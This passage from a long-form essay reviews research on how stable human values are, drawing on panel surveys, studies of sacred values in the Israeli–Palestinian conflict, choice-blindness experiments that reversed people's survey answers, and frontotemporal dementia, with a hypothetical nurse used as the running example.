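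Lersch concluded that people change persistently as they move through life, but the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. At that rate, a person ranked in the middle of a hundred people would move about three places in a decade if no one else changed.

He attributes these changes to new roles and surroundings, such as a first job or a first child, but he did not measure their effects directly. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) used four long-running panel surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to estimate how 40 measures of political belief responded to marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. It compared changes in people who went through a transition with changes in people who did not. None of the six transitions had a substantive effect, whatever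 people's age at the time or interest in politics. Other studies have found lasting change in trust and in moral outlook after particular experiences, so this result may not extend beyond politics. But it does mean that a slow trend in someone's answers is weak evidence that a life event caused it.

Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, think that the two camps mostly agree about the facts and have been asking an unhelpful question. Almost any item will show some lasting change if researchers follow enough people for long enough. So they measure how much of the lasting variation in answers comes from people changing during the survey, as opposed to differences between people that stay constant throughout it:

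ω = *V*(*C*) / (*V*(*C*) + *V*(*D*))

*V*(*C*) is the share of all variation due to lasting change within people, and *V*(*D*) is the share due to stable differences between them. ω (omega) is *V*(*C*) divided by the sum of the two. If *V*(*C*) were 6 per cent and *V*(*D*) were 60 per cent, ω would be 6/66, or 0.09, and the remaining 34 per cent of the variation would be fluctuation and error. Across 609 items, the median ω was 0.09 and the highest was 0.26.

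This does not show that people's outlooks form in childhood, because the stable differences include the effects of everything that happened before the first interview, which for a retired person includes an entire career. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last interview, ω usually fell, which suggests it would rise if panels ran longer.

### Schwartz's values over twelve years

Psychologists have also tracked the values in Schwartz's circle directly. They usually report a rank-order correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank relative to other people and 0 if the first ranking doesn't help predict the second. This correlation can stay high even if everyone's values change together. For example, if all nurses came to care less about power at the same pace, their ranking would not change.

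*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier correlations between people's answers about their values of around 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years, in groups with no particular upheaval in their lives. Careless answering can't easily explain the drop, because people would have been just as careless a month apart. Perhaps some people remembered their answers from a month before, or perhaps a mood can affect someone's answers for months but not for two years. If neither explains the drop, some people's values had changed.

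The best evidence on longer periods comes from a Dutch panel. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven interviews between 2008 and 2020, and measured nine of Schwartz's ten values.

| Years between interviews | Average correlation across the nine values |
|---|---|
| 1 (two pairs of interviews) | 0.532 and 0.549 |
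| 2 (two pairs) | 0.529 and 0.541 |
| 3 (two pairs) | 0.525 and 0.525 |
| 12 (first and last) | 0.441 |

The correlations are low even after one year, but they hardly fall over the next two. If people were only updating their values, and the questionnaire measured those values without error, the correlation over several years would be the product of the yearly correlations. A correlation of 0.54 after one year would fall to about 0.29 after two and 0.16 after three. The actual pattern looks much more like large fluctuations around a baseline.

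Over twelve years, people's values also change somewhat in a slow, lasting way. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69 in 100 people who start in the top half on a value would be in the top half a year later, and about 65 in 100 would be there twelve years later, compared with 50 in 100 by chance alone.

Leijen and colleagues found more change in younger people. The average twelve-year correlation was 0.34 for Millennials, the youngest generation in the study, and 0.47 for baby boomers. For benevolence, the value under which Schwartz's questionnaire counts honesty, it was 0.25 for Millennials and 0.49 for baby boomers. A young nurse's answers would therefore only weakly predict how much she will care about benevolence relative to others her age twelve years later.

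They also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with the same person's ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, though for a quarter of people the correlation was below 0.47. These correlations are weaker evidence that individuals keep their priorities than they seem, because any two Dutch adults would probably have fairly similar rankings. Most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom.

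Average priorities shift as people get older. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) studied one German panel of peace activists over 18 years and another of the general population over 26. Values kept changing until about age 40. In both groups, people came to care more about others, security and tradition as they aged, and less about success and power. The panels used different questionnaires, neither of them Schwartz's standard one, so the agreement between them is more informative than the exact size of the changes.

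Life events also seem to affect how much a person's values change. Across four studies, Bardi and colleagues found that values changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events, and that age made little further difference once they accounted for those events. When one value gained importance, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle of values tended to gain slightly and its opposites to lose, as his theory predicts.

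However, *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations*, which covers 25 samples of adults, reports moderate to high rank-order stability in values even through potentially life-changing transitions. All this evidence fits the modest version of the core view, that some values rarely change, but it does not support the claim that they can't change.

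### What a stable baseline could be

The American results are mainly about attitudes and behaviour, which can change or stay the same for reasons other than values. Someone may stop going to church because of bad knees, or keep the same opinion on abortion for forty years out of loyalty to a party. Studies of Schwartz's values avoid this problem, but there are few of them. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that most cover three years or less, and counts only the Dutch and German projects as studies of value development across adult life.

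Four years is also a small part of a life. If 1 in 100 people made a lasting change on some question every two years, a four-year panel could easily miss it. Over forty years, about 18 in 100 would have changed at least once, assuming everyone was equally likely to change in each period.

Even a baseline that lasted for decades could have several explanations. The nurse may consult a stored rule against lying whenever an interviewer asks. Or she may construct each answer from the same set of considerations, as in the sampling model, and her answers would then vary around a fixed baseline, as the settled dispositions model also predicts.

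A nurse's values may also last because her surroundings stay the same. If she has worked for thirty years among colleagues who disapprove of lying to patients, they may keep reminding her of the reasons not to. Changes in opinion on gay rights are some evidence for this, because many people whose views had seemed settled revised them once the public argument changed. Interviews with nurses before and after they left a ward to visit patients alone at home would help test the explanation. If their answers changed and stayed changed, the ward had been helping to keep their values stable.

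Or she may answer questions with the same bias each time. Some people choose high numbers whatever the question, and others always want to sound kind. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that their *U* includes any such bias along with real dispositions, and that three interviews cannot separate the two without untestable assumptions. Researchers can correct for a tendency to choose high numbers by scoring each value against the person's own average, as Leijen and colleagues do when they trace the priorities of each generation. That doesn't correct for a wish to sound honest. If the nurse has had that wish at every interview since she was thirty, her answers would look just as stable even if she lied to the widow every night.

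## Whether people refuse to trade their deepest values

Panel surveys don't test whether people would give up a value in exchange for something else. The nurse could rank honesty highly at every interview and still tell a patient a convenient lie for £500. Values that people refuse to trade are called sacred or protected. This refusal is weaker evidence that a value is deep than it seems, because people refuse a great many trades, and some relent when the question changes slightly.

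### What an absolute refusal would require

People will exchange most of the things they care about at some rate. A nurse who will work an extra hour for £30 but not for £20 has put a rough price on an hour of her evening. If she refuses to trade, no such price exists. Let *h* be how honest she is with her patients and *m* a sum of money. Her honesty is protected from money if

(*h*, 0) is better than (*h* − *ε*, *m*), for every *ε* > 0 and every *m*

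Here *ε* is a loss of honesty, however small. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes this as an infinite rate of substitution between two goods. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea.

Hardly anyone could live by a rule that gives one value infinite weight. If a lie is infinitely bad, so is a one-in-a-million chance of a lie, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite. A nurse who followed this rule would have to turn down any paid shift on which she might be tempted to lie. Baron and Leshner point out that people who say they would never trade life for money will still risk being run over by crossing a street to pick up a large cheque.

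The problem is worse for someone with two protected values. Suppose the nurse also refuses to trade patients' lives for anything, including honesty. Explaining a scan result fully to one patient keeps her away from the others for ten minutes, which very slightly raises the chance that one of them dies unattended. Cutting the explanation short slightly raises the chance that she misleads him. Both options carry some risk of an infinitely bad outcome, so she can't accept either. She could rank lives above honesty, but then honesty would no longer be protected against every trade.

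She can avoid conflicts between her values more easily if they are rules about her own actions, because she can usually obey both "never lie" and "never kill" by saying and doing nothing. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that protected values come from rules of this kind, and that people care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its results. Baron and Leshner report, for example, that people who hold forests sacred say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would make no difference to the forests. These people are also less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several.

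### Peace deals with money added

Early experiments on sacred values mostly asked American students about imaginary cases. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues instead surveyed people with a great deal at stake in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict: 601 Jewish settlers, many of whom would have to leave their homes if a Palestinian state were created; 535 Palestinian refugees; and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

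All of the participants opposed the compromises in question. Some, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, also said that no benefit to their people could justify accepting them. Of the settlers, 46 per cent were absolutists about keeping all of the Land of Israel. Around 80 per cent of the refugees were absolutists about their right to return to their former homes, and 54 per cent of the students were absolutists about both the right of return and Jerusalem.

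Each participant responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical deal. The first contained only the painful compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up something it held sacred without making the deal materially better. Each group had two sets of deals, and the table shows one set per group.

| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
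|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
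| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The researchers measured anger and disgust at the deal, and how much violent opposition people supported or expected from their own side. They also asked the refugees whether they would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack.

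The added benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence, but had the opposite effect on other participants. Ginges and colleagues give the sizes of these differences only in graphs, but among settlers and students the one-tailed P values were no higher than 0.0065 for violence and 0.0025 for outrage, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Absolutist refugees showed the same pattern. The mention of cash cannot be the only cause of the offence, because in one of the deals presented to settlers the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war.

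Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by 0.52, the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by 0.25, and the odds that refugees would report joy at a suicide attack by 0.52. If 20 in 100 people would otherwise have had one of these reactions, a factor of 0.52 would reduce that to about 11, and 0.25 to about 6. The evidence for an effect on settlers' average support for violence was weaker, with a P value of about 0.06. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so greater confidence probably doesn't explain their effect.

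The researchers assigned the deals at random, so the added benefit must have caused the absolutists' anger. But the researchers couldn't assign people to be absolutists, and absolutists may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as how much they distrust the other side.

*Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, 2013) lists later studies in which material incentives also backfired. These concerned Iran's nuclear programme, Islamic law in Indonesia, and the disputes over Kashmir and the Babri Masjid mosque in India. Each study involved at least one of the four researchers behind the 2007 experiments, so replications by independent teams would be more persuasive.

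In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) report asking families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers, in conversations, how much compensation society should give a bomber's family. People found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and a million much less acceptable still. A small sum could make up for a lost wage or a demolished house, but a large one would make it seem that the bomber had calculated what his death was worth.

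### Trades that people condemn others for considering

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls exchanges like these taboo trade-offs. According to *What's bad is easy*, people typically treat a trade-off as taboo when someone asks them to measure a value such as freedom in a unit they don't normally use for it, such as dollars.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues had people judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a child's liver transplant or keep it for the hospital's other needs. Other participants judged an administrator who had only one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Tetlock calls this second choice a tragic trade-off, because both sides are sacred. People thought better of the administrator choosing between the boys if he deliberated for a long time. When the choice was between a child and money,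 long deliberation made him look worse, even if he ended up saving the child.

That fits Frankfurt's idea of a volitional necessity, which takes an option out of consideration. But whatever people privately think, they also have a reason to refuse quickly and loudly, since others will judge them for hesitating. Ginges and colleagues note that some researchers concluded from such experiments that many sacred values are only "pseudosacred", and that people find ways to compromise once they would lose enough by holding out.

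### Statements people would not sell

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered people real money to contradict themselves. They showed 62 pairs of opposing statements to 43 adults, 32 of them in a brain scanner. Some pairs were trivial, such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are a Coke drinker", while others concerned belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. Participants first read every statement without responding, then chose one from each pair, and then said whether any sum would get them to give up that position in real life.

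They learned about the auction only after that. For each statement they had chosen, they could name a price between $1 and $100 for switching to its opposite, or refuse to sell. They then rolled dice to get a number up to 100. If the number was higher than their price, they sold the statement for that many dollars. This method encourages people to price honestly, because asking for more than they would really accept can only lose them a sale. At the end they signed a printed list of their statements, including any they had reversed.

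Participants put an average of 59 per cent of their answers up for sale, with individuals ranging from 8 to 100 per cent. Most of the time they either asked for $1 or refused to sell. When 28 of them faced the same choices again 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer for 96 per cent of the statements they had refused to sell, and were less consistent about the others.

These refusals cost people very little. The final payment was the average over all items, sold and unsold, so if an unsold statement counted as zero, selling one more would have added at most about $1.60. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal might only mean that the offer was too low. The consistency is also less impressive because the statements people were least willing to sell concerned the sanctity of human life, especially children's, and few people change their minds about that in a year.

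The scans showed more activity in two brain areas, the left temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, when participants first read statements they later refused to sell than when they first read the others. Earlier research had linked the first area to judgements of right and wrong and the second to retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people deal with sacred values by retrieving rules rather than weighing costs and benefits. If they are right, this is some evidence that people represent these values explicitly, for example as a stored rule against lying.

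The activity can't have been preparation for bargaining, since nobody had mentioned money yet. But each of these areas is involved in several mental processes, so activity there does not prove that someone is following a rule. The researchers also identified the areas involved in moral judgement partly from participants' later reports of which choices they had based on right and wrong, so the scans are not fully independent of what people say about themselves. The scans also can't show what someone would do if offered a million dollars.

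In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019), Hamid, Pretus and colleagues scanned men in Barcelona who supported the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba while the men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. For sacred values, the men showed less activity in areas associated with weighing the downsides of a choice. One of these areas, the inferior frontal gyrus, overlaps with the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, where Berns and colleagues had found more activity. Berns's participants were reading statements rather than rating their willingness to fight and die, so the results may not conflict, but they do not provide a consistent sign of sacredness in the brain. The review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) also cautions against generalizing from people selected for their extreme views.

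### Whether declared absolutes survive a challenge

Baron and Leshner suspected that people often call a value absolute because they haven't thought of the exceptions, just as someone may agree that all apples are red without thinking of green ones. In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. In 57 per cent of their answers, they said that no benefit could make the action acceptable. When the interviewer asked them to think of such a benefit anyway, they could for about half of these actions, but they withdrew only about 10 per cent of their absolute answers.

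A later experiment found a larger effect. Among people who had to think of exceptions for half the items, the share of absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and stayed at about 46 per cent on the rest.

The students who named an exception and kept their answer may have been inconsistent. But if Brandom is right that a practical rule can have exceptions nobody could list in advance, "never" may be a normal way to state a rule that has a few exceptions. The nurse could say she would never lie to a patient, agree that she would lie to keep him out of a gunman's path, and see no reason to take back the "never".

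Baron and Leshner also had people imagine being President of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or protecting endangered species. Even when participants had called both programmes untouchable, they judged about two-thirds of the time that neither cut would be morally wrong. They said that such choices can always be avoided in 23 per cent of these conflicts, compared with 12 per cent of other conflicts. That belief may explain how people hold several absolute values, since they would notice the contradiction only if they expected the values to conflict.

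In another experiment, people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain. The protected cases are those in which people said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then.

| Chance of harm | Approved, no protected value | Approved, protected value |
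|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Someone who meant "no harm at all" literally would never approve the wheat. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that people may treat one in ten million as zero. But in their final experiment, people with protected values responded to the amount of harm about as much as everyone else did. *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which people with protected values stopped ignoring quantities when their attention was on the net benefits.

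Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems fair for their participants, most of whom were students with no personal stake in old-growth forests or wheat. A settler may be less flexible about the house he lives in. But Ginges and colleagues identified absolutists by asking a similar question, so some of their absolutists might also have admitted exceptions if pressed.

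### How issues become sacred

Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012) argue in *Religion, group threat and sacred values* that sacred values can form quickly around a political dispute. For example, Gandhi made salt sacred in his campaign against British rule, and some Iranians came to see their country's nuclear programme as sacred. This suggests that sacred values are not always old and central parts of a person.

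Sheikh and colleagues suggest that religious ritual and threats to the group help produce this change. In a survey of 334 Americans, those who prayed and attended services more often refused to trade slightly more of their positions (a correlation of 0.10). Palestinian adolescents who took part in religious ritual more often were more likely to treat East Jerusalem and the right of return as sacred, and this link was stronger among those who felt their people were in danger. The pattern did not hold for recognition of Israel. None of these results shows that ritual or threat caused the refusals.

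They also ran an experiment with 56 people in New York. Those who answered questions about their religious practice beforehand refused to trade an average of 15.9 out of 20 positions, compared with 13.5 for those who answered them afterwards. This is a small priming study, so it needs the same caution as other priming research.

In the American survey, people refused any sum of money for an average of 22 of the 31 positions they considered, and the full list included preferences such as being "a Mac" or "a PC". Hypothetical offers are easy to refuse, so a refusal can't by itself identify someone's deepest values.

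### What moves a sacred value

Once people hold an issue sacred, other people's opinions seem to have less effect on how important they consider it. Sheikh and colleagues (2013) asked 1,200 Palestinians to rank eight values, including sovereignty over the borders and airspace of a future state. Some first read a reminder either that Palestinians strongly support this sovereignty or that Israelis strongly oppose it. Among people who did not hold sovereignty sacred, the reminder of Palestinian support raised its rank by about one place, and the reminder of Israeli opposition raised it by 1.3 places. Among people who did hold it sacred, neither reminder raised its rank by more than about 0.1 places.

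Only 16 per cent of participants did not treat sovereignty as sacred, so the comparison relies on roughly 40 people in each group. Both reminders also pushed people towards caring more about sovereignty. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would resist pressure from their own side to give up something sacred.

Hamid and colleagues falsely told the men in Barcelona that other local Pakistanis were less willing to fight and die for a value. They concluded that peers may be able to change how far someone will go to defend a sacred value. Research on former extremists likewise suggests that people often stop fighting without giving up their beliefs.

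People may also accept a trade between two sacred values. Atran and Axelrod recommend that negotiators apologise for what they sincerely regret, show respect for the other side's values, and use the ambiguity in what a sacred value requires. They cite the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, who had regarded contact with Israel as taboo but came to see his peace mission there as "truly sacred".

Offering people a religious duty in exchange doesn't always persuade them to give up a fight over sacred issues. Sheikh and colleagues asked Palestinian adolescents to imagine an Israeli invasion, then offered them a pilgrimage to Mecca instead of staying to resist. Of those who treated all three of the main disputed issues as sacred, 75 per cent turned down the pilgrimage, compared with 61 per cent of the others.

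### Bargaining, rules and depth

The refusals are hard to explain as a bargaining stance. Someone holding out for a better deal should welcome a better offer, or at least not get angrier at it. A defender of the bargaining explanation could say that the absolutists wanted an apology all along, or that martyrs are holding out for eternal glory. Atran and Axelrod reply that such reinterpretations can fit any refusal after the fact and so predict nothing. They accept that politicians sometimes exploit sacred values. A leader at a negotiating table also has more reason to bluff than a refugee answering a survey at home.

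A rule against calculating explains more of the evidence, including why a larger payment can offend more than a smaller one, why people condemn the administrator for hesitating, and why they may accept a remote risk that doesn't feel like a sale. Part of the motive is probably fear of being seen to calculate, as the fear that large payments would tarnish a martyr suggests. But the people who would not buy shares in a logging company seemed to care about their own part in the trade, even when it changed nothing. Researchers could separate these motives by making the same offers in public and in complete privacy. If refusals mostly disappeared in private, reputation would be the better explanation.

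Such a rule can express a deep value, but it doesn't have to. In the ranking study by Sheikh and colleagues, 84 per cent of Palestinians said they would never compromise on sovereignty over borders and airspace, yet on average people ranked it last of the eight values. They could still have cared a lot about it, since all eight mattered to them. But people in the control group who held some but not all of the values sacred ranked the sacred ones only half a place higher on average than the others. Likewise, the nurse's refusal of a bribe would be good evidence that she won't sell her honesty, but weak evidence of how much it matters to her compared with the widow's peace of mind.

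## What happens when a person's values are altered from outside

When someone offers the nurse money to lie, she knows her honesty is under pressure. She would have no such warning if a researcher secretly changed her answers on a survey, which would change what she believes she said about her values. She would also have no warning if a disease began to damage the front of her brain, which can change how a person feels and acts even while she goes on saying what she always said.

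### A survey that reversed people's moral opinions

Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In the first experiment on it, in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people in Sweden which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give some of them the face they had rejected. Most didn't notice the switch and explained why they preferred the face they had been given. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg (2020) recounts two critics' reply that few people care much which of two faces is prettier, and that moral issues would make a more convincing test.

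Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran that test on 160 people they met in a park. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements about general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The rest rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

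The statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued over another set. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing the statements underneath. They then turned back to the first page to discuss three of their answers, and two of the statements meant the opposite of what they had rated. Their ratings were unchanged, so someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance ought to be forbidden now seemed to think it ought to be permitted.

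Participants corrected about half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two they were shown. Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as corrected if the person objected at the time, or said after learning of the trick that something had felt wrong. Many who accepted a reversal also defended it. Three raters who read transcripts without knowing the original answers agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued clearly against their own earlier position at least once.

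People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing that their answers had been reversed. People who felt strongly about the particular statement noticed more often, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9, 31.4 per cent of reversals went unnoticed. So if the nurse tells a researcher that she has firm principles, the researcher learns little about whether she would catch a reversed answer. Her complete disagreement with a particular statement is a better guide, though this may be partly because reversing an extreme answer moves it further along the scale.

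### The same answers a week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people keep an opinion they have accepted in this way, in an experiment with 140 people and a repeat with 232 others. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, on a line from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which the software had moved across the midpoint. Half of the participants only read out each statement and said where they stood, while the others also explained why. Everyone could change an answer.

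Participants rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later, before the researchers revealed the trick. In both experiments, people accepted about half of the altered answers. The table gives combined estimates from both experiments of how far, on average, participants then moved towards the false answers they had accepted.

| | Only read the false answer out | Also argued for it |
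|---|---|---|
| A few minutes later | 20 points | 30 points |
| A week later | 10 points | 20 points |

Suppose the nurse marks 20 for "staff may tell confused patients comforting falsehoods", and the tablet shows her answer as 70. If she accepts that answer as her own and explains it, an average shift would take her to about 50 by the end of the session and back to about 40 a week later. Some people moved much further. A week after accepting a false answer, participants were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer in 41 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second. Only 12 and 17 per cent of unaltered answers had crossed the midpoint.

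These figures probably overstate the effect of the false feedback on people in general. The software chose at random which answers to alter, but participants decided which alterations to accept, and they were more likely to accept changes to answers they had been less confident about. The fairer comparison is between all altered answers, including those that people corrected, and all unaltered ones. By that measure, a single exposure to false feedback moved people about 12 or 13 points within minutes. After a week, the effect was 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, which is still lasting but much smaller than the earlier figures suggest.

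The same problem affects the finding that arguing enlarges the shift. In the first experiment, people who had to explain their answers caught 53 per cent of the alterations, compared with 44 per cent for those who didn't, so those who still accepted one may have been unusual. Across all altered answers, arguing added only about 3 points in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant. It is plausible that people persuade themselves by arguing, but these experiments don't prove it. In the second experiment, people who accepted a false answer did not shift measurably further if they argued for it longer. But among people who corrected the false answer, those who spent longer on it moved further towards it when they rated the statement again.

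Whether someone notices an alteration also seems to depend a good deal on the particular answer, so most people cannot be sorted into those who notice and those who don't. In the first experiment, 32 per cent of participants corrected neither alteration, 40 per cent corrected one and 28 per cent corrected both. If half the participants had always corrected alterations and the other half never had, nobody would have corrected exactly one. If everyone had had an even chance of correcting each alteration, the figures would have been 25, 50 and 25 per cent, which is much closer to the actual result.

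Strandberg and colleagues think that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour, much as they infer other people's. When participants see a statement again, they have a faint memory of their first answer and a fresher memory of the false one, and they settle somewhere between the two. That would explain why, within minutes, their attitudes shifted by roughly half the distance the software had moved their answers.

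The discomfort of cognitive dissonance is a rival explanation, but Strandberg saw no sign of it in hundreds of interviews. The theory also predicts that people change their attitudes mainly when they have acted by choice, but a large replication, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, found that attitudes changed whether or not people had a choice.

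### Misreading, misplaced trust and indifference

The people in the park probably did not just misread a negated sentence. They read each statement aloud, and the experimenter then restated their position, as in "so you do agree that" surveillance ought to be permitted. Their arguments also fitted the reversed statement, which would be odd if they still had the original in mind. The tablet experiments all but rule out misreading, because the software moved the mark on the line and did not change the wording.

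Some participants may have noticed the alterations and been too polite to say so. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a version in Argentina with 56 people in person and more than 3,000 online. The online participants let 55 per cent of the alterations pass, even though no experimenter was present. In a study of American voters, however, participants corrected 12 per cent of alterations face to face and 41 per cent online. Strandberg points out that the two versions differed in other ways, including how carefully the instructions told people to check their ratings, but politeness may still explain some of the failures to object.

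People may also sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. Rieznik and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer on the screen. Average confidence was 74 out of 100 for altered answers that participants had not objected to, compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) used pupil measurements and behaviour to look for switches that people detected but did not report, and it concludes that many participants are not "choice blind" at all. It suggests that people accept a false outcome when their memory of what they chose is weak or noisy. If so, the proportion of people who stay silent is an upper limit on the proportion who notice nothing.

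A more serious objection is that participants were sensible to trust the record. People expect a completed form to stay as they left it, and their own mark beside a statement is good evidence that they put it there. Even most of those who corrected a false answer believed they had given it. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, studied what predicts a correction, and Strandberg reports the reasons people gave for making one. About a third blamed themselves, for example for misreading the question. Another third blamed something external, such as a software glitch, and the rest said they had changed their minds.

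This objection explains why people accept the false answer as theirs, but not why participants found nothing to object to in the position itself about half of the time. The nurse might trust a form that says she once approved of comforting falsehoods and still say that she doesn't approve of them now. The sampling model of survey answers suggests an explanation. If the nurse has seven considerations in favour of telling the widow the truth and three against, she can sincerely give three reasons for the other side, and the false answer prompts her to look for them.

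Indifference to the issues does not seem to explain why people accept altered answers. The average reversal in the park moved an opinion by 4.4 points on the 9-point scale, so these people had at least expressed a definite view. In the 2019 experiment, the statements were blunt and divisive, such as that Sweden should abolish its monarchy, and the software could turn a 99 into a 1. Participants still corrected only 58 per cent of the alterations. Their answers about how important the issue was and how certain they felt did not help predict who would make a correction, after accounting for how extreme the original answer was.

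But there is good evidence that people protect some opinions better than others. In Argentina, supporters of the government were more likely than its opponents to catch alterations to their answers on welfare and the distribution of wealth, while its opponents were better at catching them on corruption. These issues were central to each side's case. Strandberg concedes that switching the Pope's answers on a questionnaire could not make him an atheist. But Rieznik and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is almost impossible to trick someone who agrees very strongly with a statement, since the estimated detection rate for the strongest opinions in their face-to-face experiment was only 40 per cent.

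### Answers that move and loyalties that don't

False feedback about several answers sometimes affects a larger decision. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered Swedish voters' answers before a general election so that their total scores favoured the coalition they opposed. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the alterations, and 92 per cent of participants accepted the total score. When the researchers asked again how they intended to vote, 10 per cent had switched sides and 19 per cent had gone from supporting a coalition to being undecided.

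Attempts to repeat this elsewhere have failed. None of the 56 people in the Argentine face-to-face experiment changed their intended vote, although most had accepted at least one altered answer. Some said the questions had missed what they really cared about, and others said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side. Online, 5 per cent changed their intended vote, compared with 3.9 per cent of people whose answers had not been altered, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

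The American experiment had a similar result. For *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 leadership traits, then moved their more extreme ratings towards the middle. Most participants accepted the new ratings and explained why they were open-minded. Yet when they rated each candidate's overall competence, the gap between the two was 53 points, compared with 48 in a group whose ratings were left alone. The gap was wider rather than narrower, though the difference was not statistically significant.

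So a person can lose track of what she said about a tax or a trait and keep the allegiance those answers were supposed to express. Values might be as easy to alter as the answers, or they might persist like the allegiance. In the 2012 study, answers about general principles were no harder to reverse than answers about current controversies, which suggests that stating a view as a principle does little to protect it. But Strandberg and colleagues note that little is known about whether false feedback about someone's values would change how she acts. If a researcher persuaded the nurse that she had approved of comforting falsehoods, she might defend them in the interview and still tell the widow the truth that evening.

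### When disease changes conduct

Frontotemporal dementia is a group of diseases that destroy nerve cells in the frontal and temporal lobes, often in people in their fifties or early sixties. In its behavioural variant, character usually changes before any serious memory loss. Patients may lose sympathy for others, act on impulse and stop caring what anyone thinks of them.

Some people with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia also start breaking the law. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues searched the records of 2,397 patients at an American memory clinic, and reported in 2015 that 37 per cent of those with the behavioural variant had shown criminal behaviour that began during the illness, compared with 8 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. The offences included theft, traffic violations and unwanted sexual advances. The difference is large, but patients who get into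 trouble may be more likely to reach a specialist clinic, so these rates may not hold for everyone with the disease.

These patients' own accounts of their conduct are even more relevant. In 2005, Mario Mendez and colleagues described 28 people with frontotemporal dementia, 16 of whom had behaved in seriously antisocial ways, including assaults. When interviewed, those 16 knew what they had done and that it was wrong. They said they were sorry but did nothing about it and showed no concern for the consequences.

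Another study by Mendez's group that year compared 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. All three groups still knew which kinds of behaviour were wrong. Most people immediately reject the idea of harming someone with their own hands, but the patients with frontotemporal dementia were less likely to do so when a dilemma required them to imagine it.

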